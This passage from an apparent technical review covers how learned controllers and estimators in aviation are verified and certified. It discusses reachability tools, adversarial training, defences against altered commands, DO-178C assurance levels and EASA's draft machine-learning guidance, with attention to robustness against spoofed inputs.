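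Random simulation would miss many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or one collision in about 21 million encounters. In those simulated collisions, the drone never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

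For drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the method proved safety in 32 minutes, but only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs. The proof also assumes perfect sensors, so it does not cover noisy ones. The collisions occurred under the same assumption, which makes them more convincing because sensor noise cannot explain them. However, the networks come from an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about the current ACAS Xu.

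### Reachability tools in 2026

Loose limits become looser with every time step. In the path-following example with k = 0.2 and perfect commands, a deviation of up to 1 metre shrinks to at most 0.8 metres after one second. Interval propagation does not account for how the correction depends on the position, so it subtracts a correction of up to 0.2 metres in either direction and gets a limit of 1.2 metres. After ten seconds its limit is 6.2 metres, although the true deviation is at most 0.11 metres.

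Newer tools track such links. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines linear relaxation of the network with similar bounds on the aircraft's motion, and splits cases where the result is too loose. Its tool, CLIPPER, solved 10 of 12 standard problems, more than any of the five other tools in the comparison. It proved six safety requirements and calculated the reachable states for four problems whose requirements do not hold. One of those four, a 12-variable airplane model, took 14.6 seconds. None of the tools solved a 12-variable quadcopter problem with 50 time steps.

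These results apply at separate time steps. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that also covers the motion between steps. It bounds the controller's output, holds the command constant until the next update, and encloses every path the vehicle could follow in the meantime.

Engineers can sometimes avoid tracing a system's possible trajectories by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system settles. In the path-following example with perfect commands and k = 0.2, e² is such a function because it falls by 36% every second. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to use a leading network verifier to check these functions for learned controllers. A related function, a barrier, marks a boundary that the system cannot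 cross.

### Training a controller against an adversary

Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, trained a path-following controller for a 4.9 kg drone. They trained two small networks in turn, one to adjust the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle, and the other, the adversary, to push the drone off its path. The adversary altered the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments rather than falsifying sensor readings. The limits on the size and rate of these changes were taken from flight data.

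The researchers compared this method with training on random changes of the same size. They trained four controllers for each row of the table and tested each in 1,000 simulated flights with wind, sensor noise and an adversary.

| Training | Mean distance from path | Largest distance in a flight, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes, 100 rounds | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random changes, 500 rounds | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
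| Adversary, 100 rounds | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversary, 500 rounds | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

Adversarial training produced the best controllers after 500 rounds but the worst after 100, probably because at 100 rounds the controller had not yet learned to fly well under the adversary's disturbances. The adversary used in the tests had trained against a separate, conventional controller. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant that nobody searched for the tested controllers' own weak points, so their worst cases may be worse than the tests showed.

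A controller trained for 1,000 rounds also outperformed a conventional one.

| Controller | Mean distance, random changes | Mean distance, adversary | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 2.29 m | 2.77 m | 21% |
| Conventional | 4.98 m | 5.96 m | 20% |

The learned controller was much more accurate, but the adversary increased both controllers' errors by about the same proportion. All the results come from simulation, and Marquis and colleagues caution that different designs or tuning could change them.

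### Altered commands

An attacker with access to the flight software could overwrite the commands after the controller calculates them. Robustness to false inputs does not protect against this attack, because the inputs are unaltered and the controller's output is correct.

*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) places a second learned function between the controller and the motors of a simulated quadcopter. One network condenses the last 80 time steps of the aircraft's motion and commands into 15 numbers that indicate whether an attack is under way. The controller uses these numbers to produce a command and a prediction of the aircraft's next state. A small monitor network then receives the 15 numbers, the prediction and the possibly altered command, and outputs a corrected command. During training, a "teacher" version receives the details of each attack, and the version used in flight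 learns to imitate it without those details.

The table shows the share of missions completed under attack. ARMOR is an earlier defence designed for false sensor data.

| Command under attack | Ordinary learned controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18% | 25% | 95% |
| Roll | 19% | 23% | 94% |
| Thrust | 61% | 68% | 97% |
| Gain (overall speed) | 64% | 85% | 94% |
| All four | 0% | 0% | 67% |

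With ASGARD, the aircraft never crashed when one command was attacked, and it crashed in 10% of missions when all four were attacked. ASGARD also completed every mission in a test where the false roll command grew gradually. It was less effective against attacks it had not been trained on. After training only on altered gain, it completed 44% of missions with altered pitch.

The defence assumes that an attacker can change the commands but not the networks, which sit in read-only memory. It does not protect against an attacker who alters a command after the monitor has corrected it. The monitor also replaces every command, even when there is no attack, so its own errors go straight to the motors. It therefore has more authority than a runtime monitor that can only reject an output, and Salehi and Pattabiraman do not prove a bound on its errors.

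### Certified robust control

A controller can also be designed to tolerate every error that an attack could cause in a learned estimate. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this for road vehicles, not aircraft. A network estimates tyre grip from a camera image, and the controller uses the estimate to steer and choose a safe speed. An attack that makes a snowy road look dry could cause the car to drive too fast.

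The method applies median smoothing to the network, which gives a range for the grip estimate under any attack of a stated size. The controller then chooses a speed and steering settings that keep the car stable for every grip value in that range. The car must drive more slowly when the range is wider.

In tests on three sets of road images, attacks on the unprotected regression model raised the researchers' measure of instability from 0 to 200. With smoothing and the robust controller, the measure stayed at 0, and the permitted speed was within about 1% of the unprotected car's speed when not under attack. A classifier version, which chose among weather or road types, was less successful, and its best instability scores under attack were between about 6 and 19.

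The guarantee assumes that the smoothed model's error on unaltered images is at most β. Smoothing does not establish this limit, so it has to come from testing or another proof. The published formula also centres the range on the original image, but a controller in operation receives only the altered one. A safe version calculates the range from the altered image and widens it by β at each end.

Suppose a smoothed network estimates an aircraft's airspeed at 150 knots, an attack could shift the estimate by up to 6 knots, and β is 3 knots. The true airspeed then lies between 141 and 159 knots, and the controller must be stable throughout that range. The controller's design therefore determines how much error in the learned estimate is acceptable.

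## What existing certification rules require

An aviation authority approves an aircraft function through a series of assessments. The worst harm the function could cause determines how rare that harm must be and how carefully engineers must develop the software. The assessments are the same whether a neural network or a hand-written formula does the calculation, but the later ones rely on the assumption that a person designed the program's behaviour.

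### Failure conditions

For large aeroplanes, the requirements start with rule 25.1309, which has the same number in the American and European regulations. The FAA's guidance on this rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a failure condition as a condition affecting the aircraft or people that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. Engineers check each function for these conditions, commonly using the methods in the industry standard ARP4761A, and assign each condition to one of five classes. The last two columns of the table are used in later steps.

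| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or increase in crew workload | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
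| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or increase in workload | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The probabilities are averages over the lives of all aircraft of a type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would log 90 million hours. A major condition at its limit would occur about 900 times, while a catastrophic one would have less than a one-in-ten chance of occurring. A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition. The FAA does not require a probability calculation for minor conditions. Targets differ for some other aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that EASA's conditions for vertical take-off aircraft apply the 10⁻⁹ figure to catastrophic failures in only one category.

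The assessment covers both missing and wrong outputs. Rushby (2011) observes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that wrong outputs are often more serious. A crew can see that something has failed when the arrival time is blank, but may not notice when it is wrong.

### Why software has no failure probability

Pumps wear out, so engineers can measure how often they fail and calculate the chance of losing a hydraulic system. But a software error is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that engineers have no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such design errors. The probability targets therefore apply to failure conditions, and the safety assessment assigns no failure probability to the software itself. A Rapita Systems table lists a failure rate beside each software level,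 which readers could easily mistake for a claim that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

FAA guidance says that engineers can test a simple system completely, but that complex systems have too many states to test this way. For complex systems, applicants use development assurance instead of a failure rate. They show that planned activities have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where the possible harm is greater.

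A very small learned function might still qualify for exhaustive input testing. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists this among the alternative methods in the software standard. The two-input arrival estimator, with rounded inputs, has only 10,476 cases to test.

### Assurance levels and software objectives

Under ARP4754B, the industry standard for developing aircraft systems, engineers assign each function a development assurance level based on the severity of its worst failure condition. They then assign a level to each item of software or hardware that performs the function. LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing* gives the usual scale, from Level A for catastrophic conditions to Level E for those with no effect.

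DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) sets the objectives for software at each level. The counts in the table are from Rapita. *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA paper by Holloway, gives the same counts except at Level C, where it lists 63.

Most of the technical objectives at Level D concern the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and the finished program. The high-level requirements must comply with the system's requirements, and the program must comply with the high-level requirements. Level C adds objectives for the detailed design, the source code, and structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Levels B and A use stricter measures of coverage.

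Many objectives concern how the software is developed more than the software itself. Holloway judged that 21 of the 71 Level A objectives bear directly on whether the software is correct. Another 36 support confidence that it is, for example through change control, and 14 supply context.

EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way to comply, but allows others that ensure equivalent software safety. Meeting DO-178C's objectives shows that the software matches its requirements. Holloway points out that arguing the software is safe also requires assuming that those requirements are valid and that the software was assigned the right software level, both of which depend on the separate safety assessment.

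### The same estimate at different levels

The table below applies this process to three uses of a learned output. The classes are illustrative, since a real assessment would depend on the rest of the aircraft.

| Learned output | Possible effect of a wrong value | Plausible class | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival time shown to the crew as advice | Unnecessary replanning | Minor | D |
| Arrival time used to fly to a required time | Wrong speed, smaller gap to other traffic | Major | C |
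| Elevator command with full authority | Loss of control | Catastrophic | A |

The first two rows could use the same network with the same weights. If the estimate is only advice, an error causes extra work, and the FAA's example of a minor increase in workload is a routine change of flight plan. If the network is connected to the speed control, the 95-second error in the running example would accelerate the aircraft from 400 to about 435 knots, and it would gain about 0.6 NM a minute on an aircraft ahead still flying at 400 knots. Limits on the commanded speed might reduce the class to minor, while a busy approach with little spacing might raise it.

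EASA's rule CS 25.671 requires a flight control system to keep responding appropriately in any attitude that operating or environmental conditions could cause. A learned controller tested only around normal flight would not meet it.

An applicant cannot lower a failure's severity classification just by having a pilot act on the estimate. If the safety case relies on the crew to catch an error, the FAA expects the applicant to verify that the system indicates the error, that the crew will recognize it, and that they can respond in time. A 95-second error produces no indication. An error in the advisory estimate is still plausibly minor, because it would cause little harm even if nobody noticed it.

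The probability targets also affect how an assessor should treat satellite interference. FAA guidance counts the condition of navigation services as an external event that a safety assessment must consider. IATA's provisional figure for 2025 was 57.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights, or about 0.029 per flight hour if a flight lasts two hours. At that rate, a major failure condition stays within 10⁻⁵ per flight hour only if no more than about one signal loss in 2,900 leads to it. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 8,600 independent interference cases without a failure. The probability in this calculation is that of receiving bad inputs, since the software's response to each input is fixed.

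### Software on the ground

Many arrival-time models, including EUROCONTROL's PETA, run on the ground, where rule 25.1309 does not apply. The ground counterpart of DO-178C is DO-278A, or ED-109A in Europe, which covers software for communication, navigation, surveillance and air traffic management. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes the two standards as very similar but used under different regulatory schemes. DO-278A uses numbered assurance levels, with AL1 for software that could contribute to a catastrophe.

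The assurance required also depends on how the estimate is used. A model that only helps an airline assign gates has little or no effect on safety. The same model would need more assurance if controllers relied on it to sequence landings, and still more if its output went directly to aircraft as required arrival times.

### Where learning breaks the chain

DO-178C assumes that engineers write requirements and then refine them into a design and code. They must be able to trace each line of code back to a requirement, and each requirement forward to the code that implements it.

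The training data define much of a learned model's intended behavior. A written requirement for the Singapore arrival model could limit its error, but nobody specified how much a western arrival should slow down or how far it should turn. The model learned this from 23 days of traffic. Vidot and colleagues argue that engineers must therefore describe the operating domain thoroughly and show that the data represent it. If the 23 days included no prolonged thunderstorms, part of the intended behavior would be missing, and reviewing the written requirements would not reveal the gap.

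Tracing the code to requirements is easy but uninformative, because most of the code only multiplies and adds. The behaviour comes from the weights, and no single weight implements a requirement. If the weights are stored in a separate data file, DO-178C requires engineers to verify all the behaviour that the file produces. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider this impossible for a large model.

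Structural coverage also loses its purpose. In conventional software, code that no requirements-based test has reached may be an unintended function or a sign of a missing requirement. In a neural network, a single test can run every line. The small network used earlier to explain formal verification has three formulas, and any input runs all three. If the programmer writes each ReLU as an if-statement, two tests cover both branches of both units:

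- With x1 and x2 both at 0.1, both units are on and the output is −0.7.
- With x1 at −0.1 and x2 at 0, both units are off and the output is 0.

Coverage is now complete, but the true output range is −0.9 to 2.5, so the tests have missed both extremes.

Tests can achieve full decision coverage of boosted trees and still miss most of the regions in which the output can differ, even though programmers can write the trees' thresholds as ordinary if-statements. In the earlier example with 12 distance thresholds and 20 speed thresholds, suppose each tree has just one threshold. Two tests, one with an input below all the thresholds and one with an input above them all, would exercise both outcomes of all 32 decisions but reach only 2 of the 273 regions.

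Cofer (2023) concludes that coverage of a neural network cannot detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data. Part of the danger is that an applicant could still meet the coverage objective, reporting 100% coverage of a network that contains large errors.

### The 2021 statement of concerns

In April 2021, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE published a joint review, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which compares the existing standards for airborne and ground systems with typical machine-learning development and outlines what a new standard would need. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the review's main conclusion is that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own.

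Besides traceability and unintended behaviour, the review raises the difficulty of explaining a model's outputs and of combining the model with conventional systems. For example, a conventional planning tool may treat an arrival time as exact, although the estimator's accuracy can be described only by a distribution of errors. The tool's software could meet every DO-178C objective and still respond badly to an unusually large error.

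Bezzecchi and colleagues are mainly concerned that American and European regulators are solving these problems in different ways. EASA is writing general guidance first, while the FAA is learning from individual projects. To avoid two separate approvals for every product, they propose that:

- both authorities accept the joint machine-learning standard now in preparation, ED-324/ARP6983;
- they use the existing US–EU safety agreement to recognize each other's findings;
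- they review some pilot projects together; and
- they publish their interim expectations for common uses, while developers build components that can satisfy the stricter authority.

These proposals are sensible ways to reduce cost, though they come from employees of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, who have an obvious interest in a single approval. But agreement between regulators would not make weights traceable or coverage meaningful, and none of the proposals deals with deliberate attack.

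### The case for approval at low criticality

Dmitriev and colleagues argue that engineers can already meet every Level D objective with a neural network with fixed weights. They treat training as part of system development and hand the finished network to the software team as a detailed design. The software team then writes code for the network's arithmetic and tests the finished program against ordinary written requirements for what the function must do.

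This works because Level D has no objectives for detailed design, source code or structural coverage, so the standard does not require traceability in the part of the network that lacks it. The weights also have to be part of the program, because putting them in a separate data file would make the objective that Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible apply. From Level C upward, the lack of traceability is an obstacle.

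Collins Aerospace has tested this route with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved a Level D issue paper, a project-specific document that records an agreed way to comply. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the network had to meet the usual assurance requirements in full. In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins describes more than a year of direct work with the FAA and says the company verifies a feature by its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice".

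The Collins project shows that the existing process can accommodate a learned function. It is weaker evidence that the process can accommodate arrival estimators, because engineers could presumably check the cruise-altitude network against the slower algorithm it replaced, and arrival estimators have no such reference.

Ford also stresses that a frozen network is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. This makes tests repeatable but does not make the output stable. The illustrative estimator's output shifts by 95 seconds every time it receives the same false data, so an attacker can rely on that shift.

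Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, in *ML meets aerospace*, suggest that airborne AI may need a new certification approach. This is compatible with the view of Dmitriev and colleagues if it concerns the higher assurance levels. A systematic review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) found that no single method is sufficient at every level, because formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural limits each meet only some of the objectives. The FAA has nevertheless sponsored research at Level A, a study by GE researchers titled *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026).

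### Two meanings of robustness

DO-178C already requires robustness, even at Level D. In the standard, the word refers to how the program responds to abnormal inputs and conditions, such as a missing value or an impossible speed, whereas adversarial inputs can look entirely normal.

| Input to the arrival estimator | Kind of test | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| 120 NM and 400 knots, both true | Normal range | About 18 minutes |
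| 120 NM and −400 knots | DO-178C robustness | Reject the input or flag a fault |
| 121 NM and 390 knots, when the truth is 120 NM and 400 knots | Adversarial robustness | An estimate within the tolerance |

The third row shows why the existing robustness tests are not enough. Both values are within the normal range, so a filter for impossible inputs would accept them.

An applicant can bring adversarial robustness into the existing process by writing it as a requirement. For example, at any point in a stated domain, input errors of up to 1 NM and 10 knots must not move the estimate by more than 60 seconds. The software must then meet this requirement like any other. The applicant could offer a proof under DO-333, the DO-178C supplement on formal methods. If nobody writes the requirement, the software can meet all its objectives without anyone searching for the worst case.

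### Deliberate interference and the security standards

FAA guidance on safety assessment excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts" from its definition of an external event. *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (Aerospace Industries Association, 2024) describes the separate security process that covers deliberate interference.

In Europe, CS 25.1319 requires aircraft systems to be protected against cyberattack. An accepted way to comply is to follow two industry standards, DO-326A/ED-202A for the security process and DO-356A/ED-203A for the methods. Engineers identify threats, assess how severely they could affect the aircraft, and assign security assurance levels, which are similar in role to development assurance levels. In early 2024, the FAA was applying matching requirements through special conditions while it prepared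 a formal rule.

The EU's Part-IS regulations require manufacturers, airports, airlines, maintenance companies and training organizations to manage information-security risks that could affect aviation safety. For a learned model, this could include protecting its weight files and the computers that hold its training data.

Ground systems, which include many arrival-time models, have less specific security guidance. As of February 2024, the association had found no security standard equivalent to DO-278A for individual ground applications.

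Existing standards address familiar weaknesses, such as errors in the code that reads external messages. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, they do not protect against poisoned training data or address attackers who extract a model to study it or create conditions in which the system bypasses the model. The association also warned that the committees drafting the machine-learning standards were considering accidental errors but not deliberate ones, and urged them to cover both in the first edition.

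### What separate teams can miss

The division between safety and security is hard to apply to interference with satellite navigation. The safety team treats a position error caused by a solar storm as an external event, while the security team handles a forged position aimed at the aircraft. Military jamming that affects a passing airliner is intentional but not aimed at that aircraft, so either team could reasonably leave it to the other.

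Even when the security and safety teams consider the same false data, both may miss how much the learned model adds to the error. Suppose the tolerance is 60 seconds. The security team estimates the effect of a 1 NM and 10 knot falsification with the simple arrival formula instead of the network, gets 37 seconds and rates the threat as harmless. The safety team tests the network, but with random sensor noise instead of a deliberate attack, so it rarely sees the damaging combination. Both teams therefore miss the network's 95-second error.

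When safety and security teams work separately, safety engineers can also wrongly assume that failures are independent. If two position sources each give misleading data with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, and their failures are independent, the probability that both are wrong in the same hour is 10⁻⁸. If both depend on satellite signals, one transmitter could mislead them together, and the probability could be as high as 10⁻⁴. Safety engineers already look for common causes of failure, but they need the security team to tell them which ones an attacker could create.

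Security measures also affect safety. The ADS-B attack detector described earlier would raise roughly 4,100 false alarms a day at a busy airport, and each could remove a valid input from the estimator. The safety team would have to assess that loss of data as a failure condition. If the security team instead asks for retraining to remove a vulnerability, the safety team has to repeat its tests and proofs on the new network.

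## What the proposed machine-learning rules would add

Under the existing rules, an applicant can certify a learned function without anyone searching for its worst case. EASA and the industry's standards committees have drafted texts that explicitly call for evidence of stability and robustness. As of early December 2026, none of these texts is a general rule that applicants must follow.

### What is in force and what is draft

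EASA's most developed text is its concept paper on machine learning. EASA describes the current version, Issue 2 of March 2024, as a set of usable objectives, not yet definitive guidance. EASA can still make an objective binding on a single product by referring to it in a Certification Review Item, a document written for one project. According to EASA's May 2023 AI roadmap, the first two concept papers already applied to certification projects through special conditions.

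*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), states that no certification processes are available for AI-based aviation systems. This is true of general processes, but special conditions are used instead for individual projects.

The table draws on a status paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, and on *WG-114*, EUROCAE's web page for the committee responsible for the joint industry standard. EASA publishes draft rules as Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs).

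| Text | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | EASA guidance | Published March 2024, applied project by project |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | EASA guidance | Draft of 3 June 2026, comments closed 12 August |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed EASA specifications | Draft of 10 November 2025, comments closed March 2026 |
| Second EASA proposal | Rules for individual aviation domains | Planned for 2026 |
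| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard | Draft, publication target 31 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Law | In force since 1 August 2024, obligations phased in |

### How much the machine decides

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by the relationship between the system and the person using it. The arrival-time examples are illustrative.

| Level | Relationship | Arrival-time example |
|---|---|---|
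| 0 | The system gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Estimates stored for a study of past delays |
| 1 | The system supports a person's analysis or decision | Estimate shown to a controller or crew |
| 2 | The system decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Estimate sets the aircraft's speed while the crew watches |
| 3 | The system operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Estimate sets the speed of an aircraft that nobody is watching |

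EASA's objectives depend on both the AI level, which measures authority, and the development assurance level, which measures possible harm. The two do not necessarily rise together. For example, a braking distance shown to a crew is only Level 1, although a wrong value could contribute to a runway overrun.

EASA also notes that having a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. Its status paper applies this principle to AI tools that airlines and other approved organizations use on the ground. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it needs qualification if people rely on those outputs in a safety-related activity without that check. A dispatcher can't verify an arrival estimate by glancing at it, because an error of 95 seconds would not be visible.

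### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Conventional development follows a V-shaped process in which engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests that compare each stage with its requirements. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, forming a W. According to Werner and colleagues, the purpose of learning assurance is to find and correct errors in the learning process, with enough confidence that the model reaches its required performance.

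The main account of the steps used here comes from Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report*, the result of a two-year project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out for EASA. Applied to the Singapore arrival model, the process would run as follows:

1. **Requirements.** System engineers state what the estimator must do, how large its errors may be, and the conditions in which it must work.
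2. **Data management.** The team collects and prepares flights and divides them into sets for training, tuning and testing. It has to show that they represent the stated conditions, which one October of traffic could hardly do for a whole year.
3. **Learning process management.** The team chooses the type of model, the measure of error and the training method.
4. **Training.** The algorithm sets the weights.
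5. **Learning process verification.** The team tests the trained model's accuracy on unseen flights, its stability and its robustness.
6. **Implementation.** Engineers turn the trained model into the inference model, meaning the version that will run on the operational computer.
7. **Inference model verification.** The team repeats the checks on that version, because compression or different arithmetic may have changed its behaviour.
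8. **Independent data and learning verification.** A separate check covers the data and the learning process.

The finished component then returns to the conventional process, where engineers test it against the original requirements. The sequence would help prevent some of the omissions described earlier. For example, a proof about the trained weights would not complete step 7 if the installed software used a different table to convert raw values to ranks.

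### Specifying the operating domain

Almost every step depends on a description of the conditions the model must handle. EASA uses two such descriptions, the operational domain for the whole system and the more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component. Car makers use "ODD" for the whole system's conditions, which often causes confusion.

EASA's objective DA-03 asks the applicant to define the ODD's parameters and trace them to the operational domain where applicable. The concept paper does not prescribe a method, so Werner and colleagues propose one with five steps:

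1. Write a concept of operations covering the present system, the reason for changing it, the proposed system, the division of tasks between people and machine, and a set of scenarios. Some scenarios must take the system outside its intended conditions, to show what it falls back on.
2. Set out the operational domain as a table.
3. Break the system into functions and identify which of them a learned component will perform. This addresses objective CO-06.
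4. Derive the component's ODD, with a range and a distribution for each parameter.
5. Use the ODD to guide the design of the component, especially the choice of inputs.

Here is what steps 2 and 4 might produce for an arrival estimator. The entries are illustrative.

| Operational domain | ODD parameter | Range | What the data must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving aircraft up to 300 NM out | Distance | 10–300 NM | Every direction of arrival |
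| Cruise, descent and approach | Ground speed | 150–500 knots | Realistic pairs of speed and distance |
| Either landing direction | Runway direction | Two values | Flights during a change of runway |
| Local weather, including storms | Values from the airport report | Local extremes | All seasons |
| Areas with satellite interference | None | None | Nothing, unless someone adds it |

Distributions matter because ranges alone include cases that rarely occur. An aircraft 300 NM away at 150 knots is within the distance and speed ranges, but the training set may contain no such case.

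The last row shows a weakness in relying on the ODD. No input to the Singapore model records interference. The ODD constrains the reported values, so a report of 121 NM and 390 knots falls well inside it whether or not the report is true. An aircraft that is actually at 305 NM but broadcasts 299 NM would also pass an ODD check, although it is outside the domain for which the team built the model. The ODD description therefore needs to specify how far each reported value may be from the true value, which amounts to defining a perturbation set.

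Werner and colleagues tested their method on PyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression, and obtained a more detailed ODD than others had produced for the same use. The ODD may still be incomplete, and they state that the method meets only some of EASA's objectives.

### Generalization, stability and robustness

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* summarizes Issue 2's requirements for the model itself. The applicant must provide quantifiable generalization bounds, verify the model against a formal specification, and show that its behaviour is stable and robust across the entire ODD, including edge and corner cases.

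A generalization bound limits how much worse a model may do on new cases than on the cases used to assess it. The simplest version uses a separate test set. With 95% confidence, the true share of flights outside the tolerance is at most

share in the test + √(ln 20 / 2n)

where n is the number of independent test flights. If 2% of the roughly 1,070 flights in the Singapore test set were outside the tolerance, the bound would be about 5.7%. Like the 3/n limit, it does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses.

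Belkacem and colleagues explain that EASA separates stability from robustness by the kind of input. Stability applies to regular inputs, such as a position report with its normal error, and robustness to adverse ones, including outliers, inputs from outside the expected distribution and adversarial cases. The general ISO and IEC standards for AI put both under "robustness". DO-178C uses the same word for a program's response to abnormal inputs, so "robustness" in a compliance report could have any of the three meanings unless the report names the document it follows.

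EASA also distinguishes three things an applicant might assess for stability. A training algorithm is stable if small changes in the data produce a similar model. The trained model and the inference model are stable if small changes in the input produce similar outputs. Retraining the Singapore model without one day's flights would test the stability of the training algorithm, and altering one aircraft's reported speed would test the stability of the trained and inference models.

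### What MLEAP found about the methods

The MLEAP project examined whether applicants could meet these demands with existing tools. Its aviation cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of aircraft damage in images, and networks for the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. None was an arrival-time model, though the ACAS Xu networks, like arrival-time models, take a few numeric inputs.

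The evidence on data was the weakest. Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, but none of the methods they tried could isolate even some of these factors. They conclude that experts still have to interpret the results. An applicant's claim that a month of arrivals is "representative" is therefore a reasoned opinion, even if a tool produced the number behind it.

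Generalization bounds were precise enough to support confidence in the test results for networks of moderate size, but were inconclusive for deep networks. Some measures based on the size of a network's weights were negatively correlated with performance on new data. Two attempts to correct unbalanced data for the ACAS Xu networks did not clearly improve generalization, although they may have helped stability and robustness.

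For robustness, the project compared three families of methods. The table condenses its initial ratings, which preceded the experiments.

| Property | Trials and expert judgement | Statistical tests | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable |
| Stability of the trained or inference model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
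| Robustness in corner cases | Only for specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Suitable alongside statistical tests |
| States a system can reach over time | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable |
| Use on large problems | Needs people | By sampling | Locally |

The rating of statistical tests as suitable for stability is generous. Sampling can measure how often ordinary noise moves the output too far, but it can easily miss the worst case, as in the earlier example of a fault that occupied one part in 1.6 billion of the perturbation set. Belkacem and colleagues recognize that high-dimensional inputs make exhaustive sampling infeasible, and they recommend combining methods.

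For an applicant, the most important finding from Belkacem and colleagues is that most properties that can be verified today are local, except where a model has few enough inputs for a global check. Issue 2 calls for evidence across the entire ODD, but they still conclude that EASA's requirements are applicable. That is fair if "evidence" includes a reasoned sample of local results. If it means proof, only small models could comply, and the Singapore model's thirteen inputs are already too many. The argument for a model of that size would depend heavily on the choice of test points.

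### What Proposed Issue 3 changes

Issue 2 covers supervised and unsupervised learning for Levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 3, announced by EASA (2026), adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from an explicit store of knowledge) and Level 3. It is the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap.

If the guidance included reinforcement learning, it would cover many of the learned flight controllers described earlier. These controllers are not trained on a dataset of correct answers, so the question is whether their training scenarios, rather than their data, are representative. A controller trained with ideal sensors, like the one for the simulated Cessna Citation, would have a clear gap in its training scenarios if its operating domain included false airspeed readings.

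According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm (2026)*, a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system and aims to bound and manage the uncertainty instead. The declared domains substitute for tracing behaviour to requirements. An applicant can no longer trace an output to a requirement, but can show that it occurred under conditions for which the team had prepared and tested the model.

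For Level 3, the draft proposes two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only after the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, an independent system monitors as an attentive human would. The two systems would also need independent data, since one spoofed satellite signal could otherwise mislead both.

Another proposal would let a dedicated EASA board lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably provides a net safety benefit. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions and could not go below a fixed floor. The case for this is strong where the alternative is no warning system at all. But because the benefit is an average, a function that prevents many ordinary accidents could qualify for less scrutiny of the rare inputs that make it fail, and an attacker could deliberately exploit those inputs.

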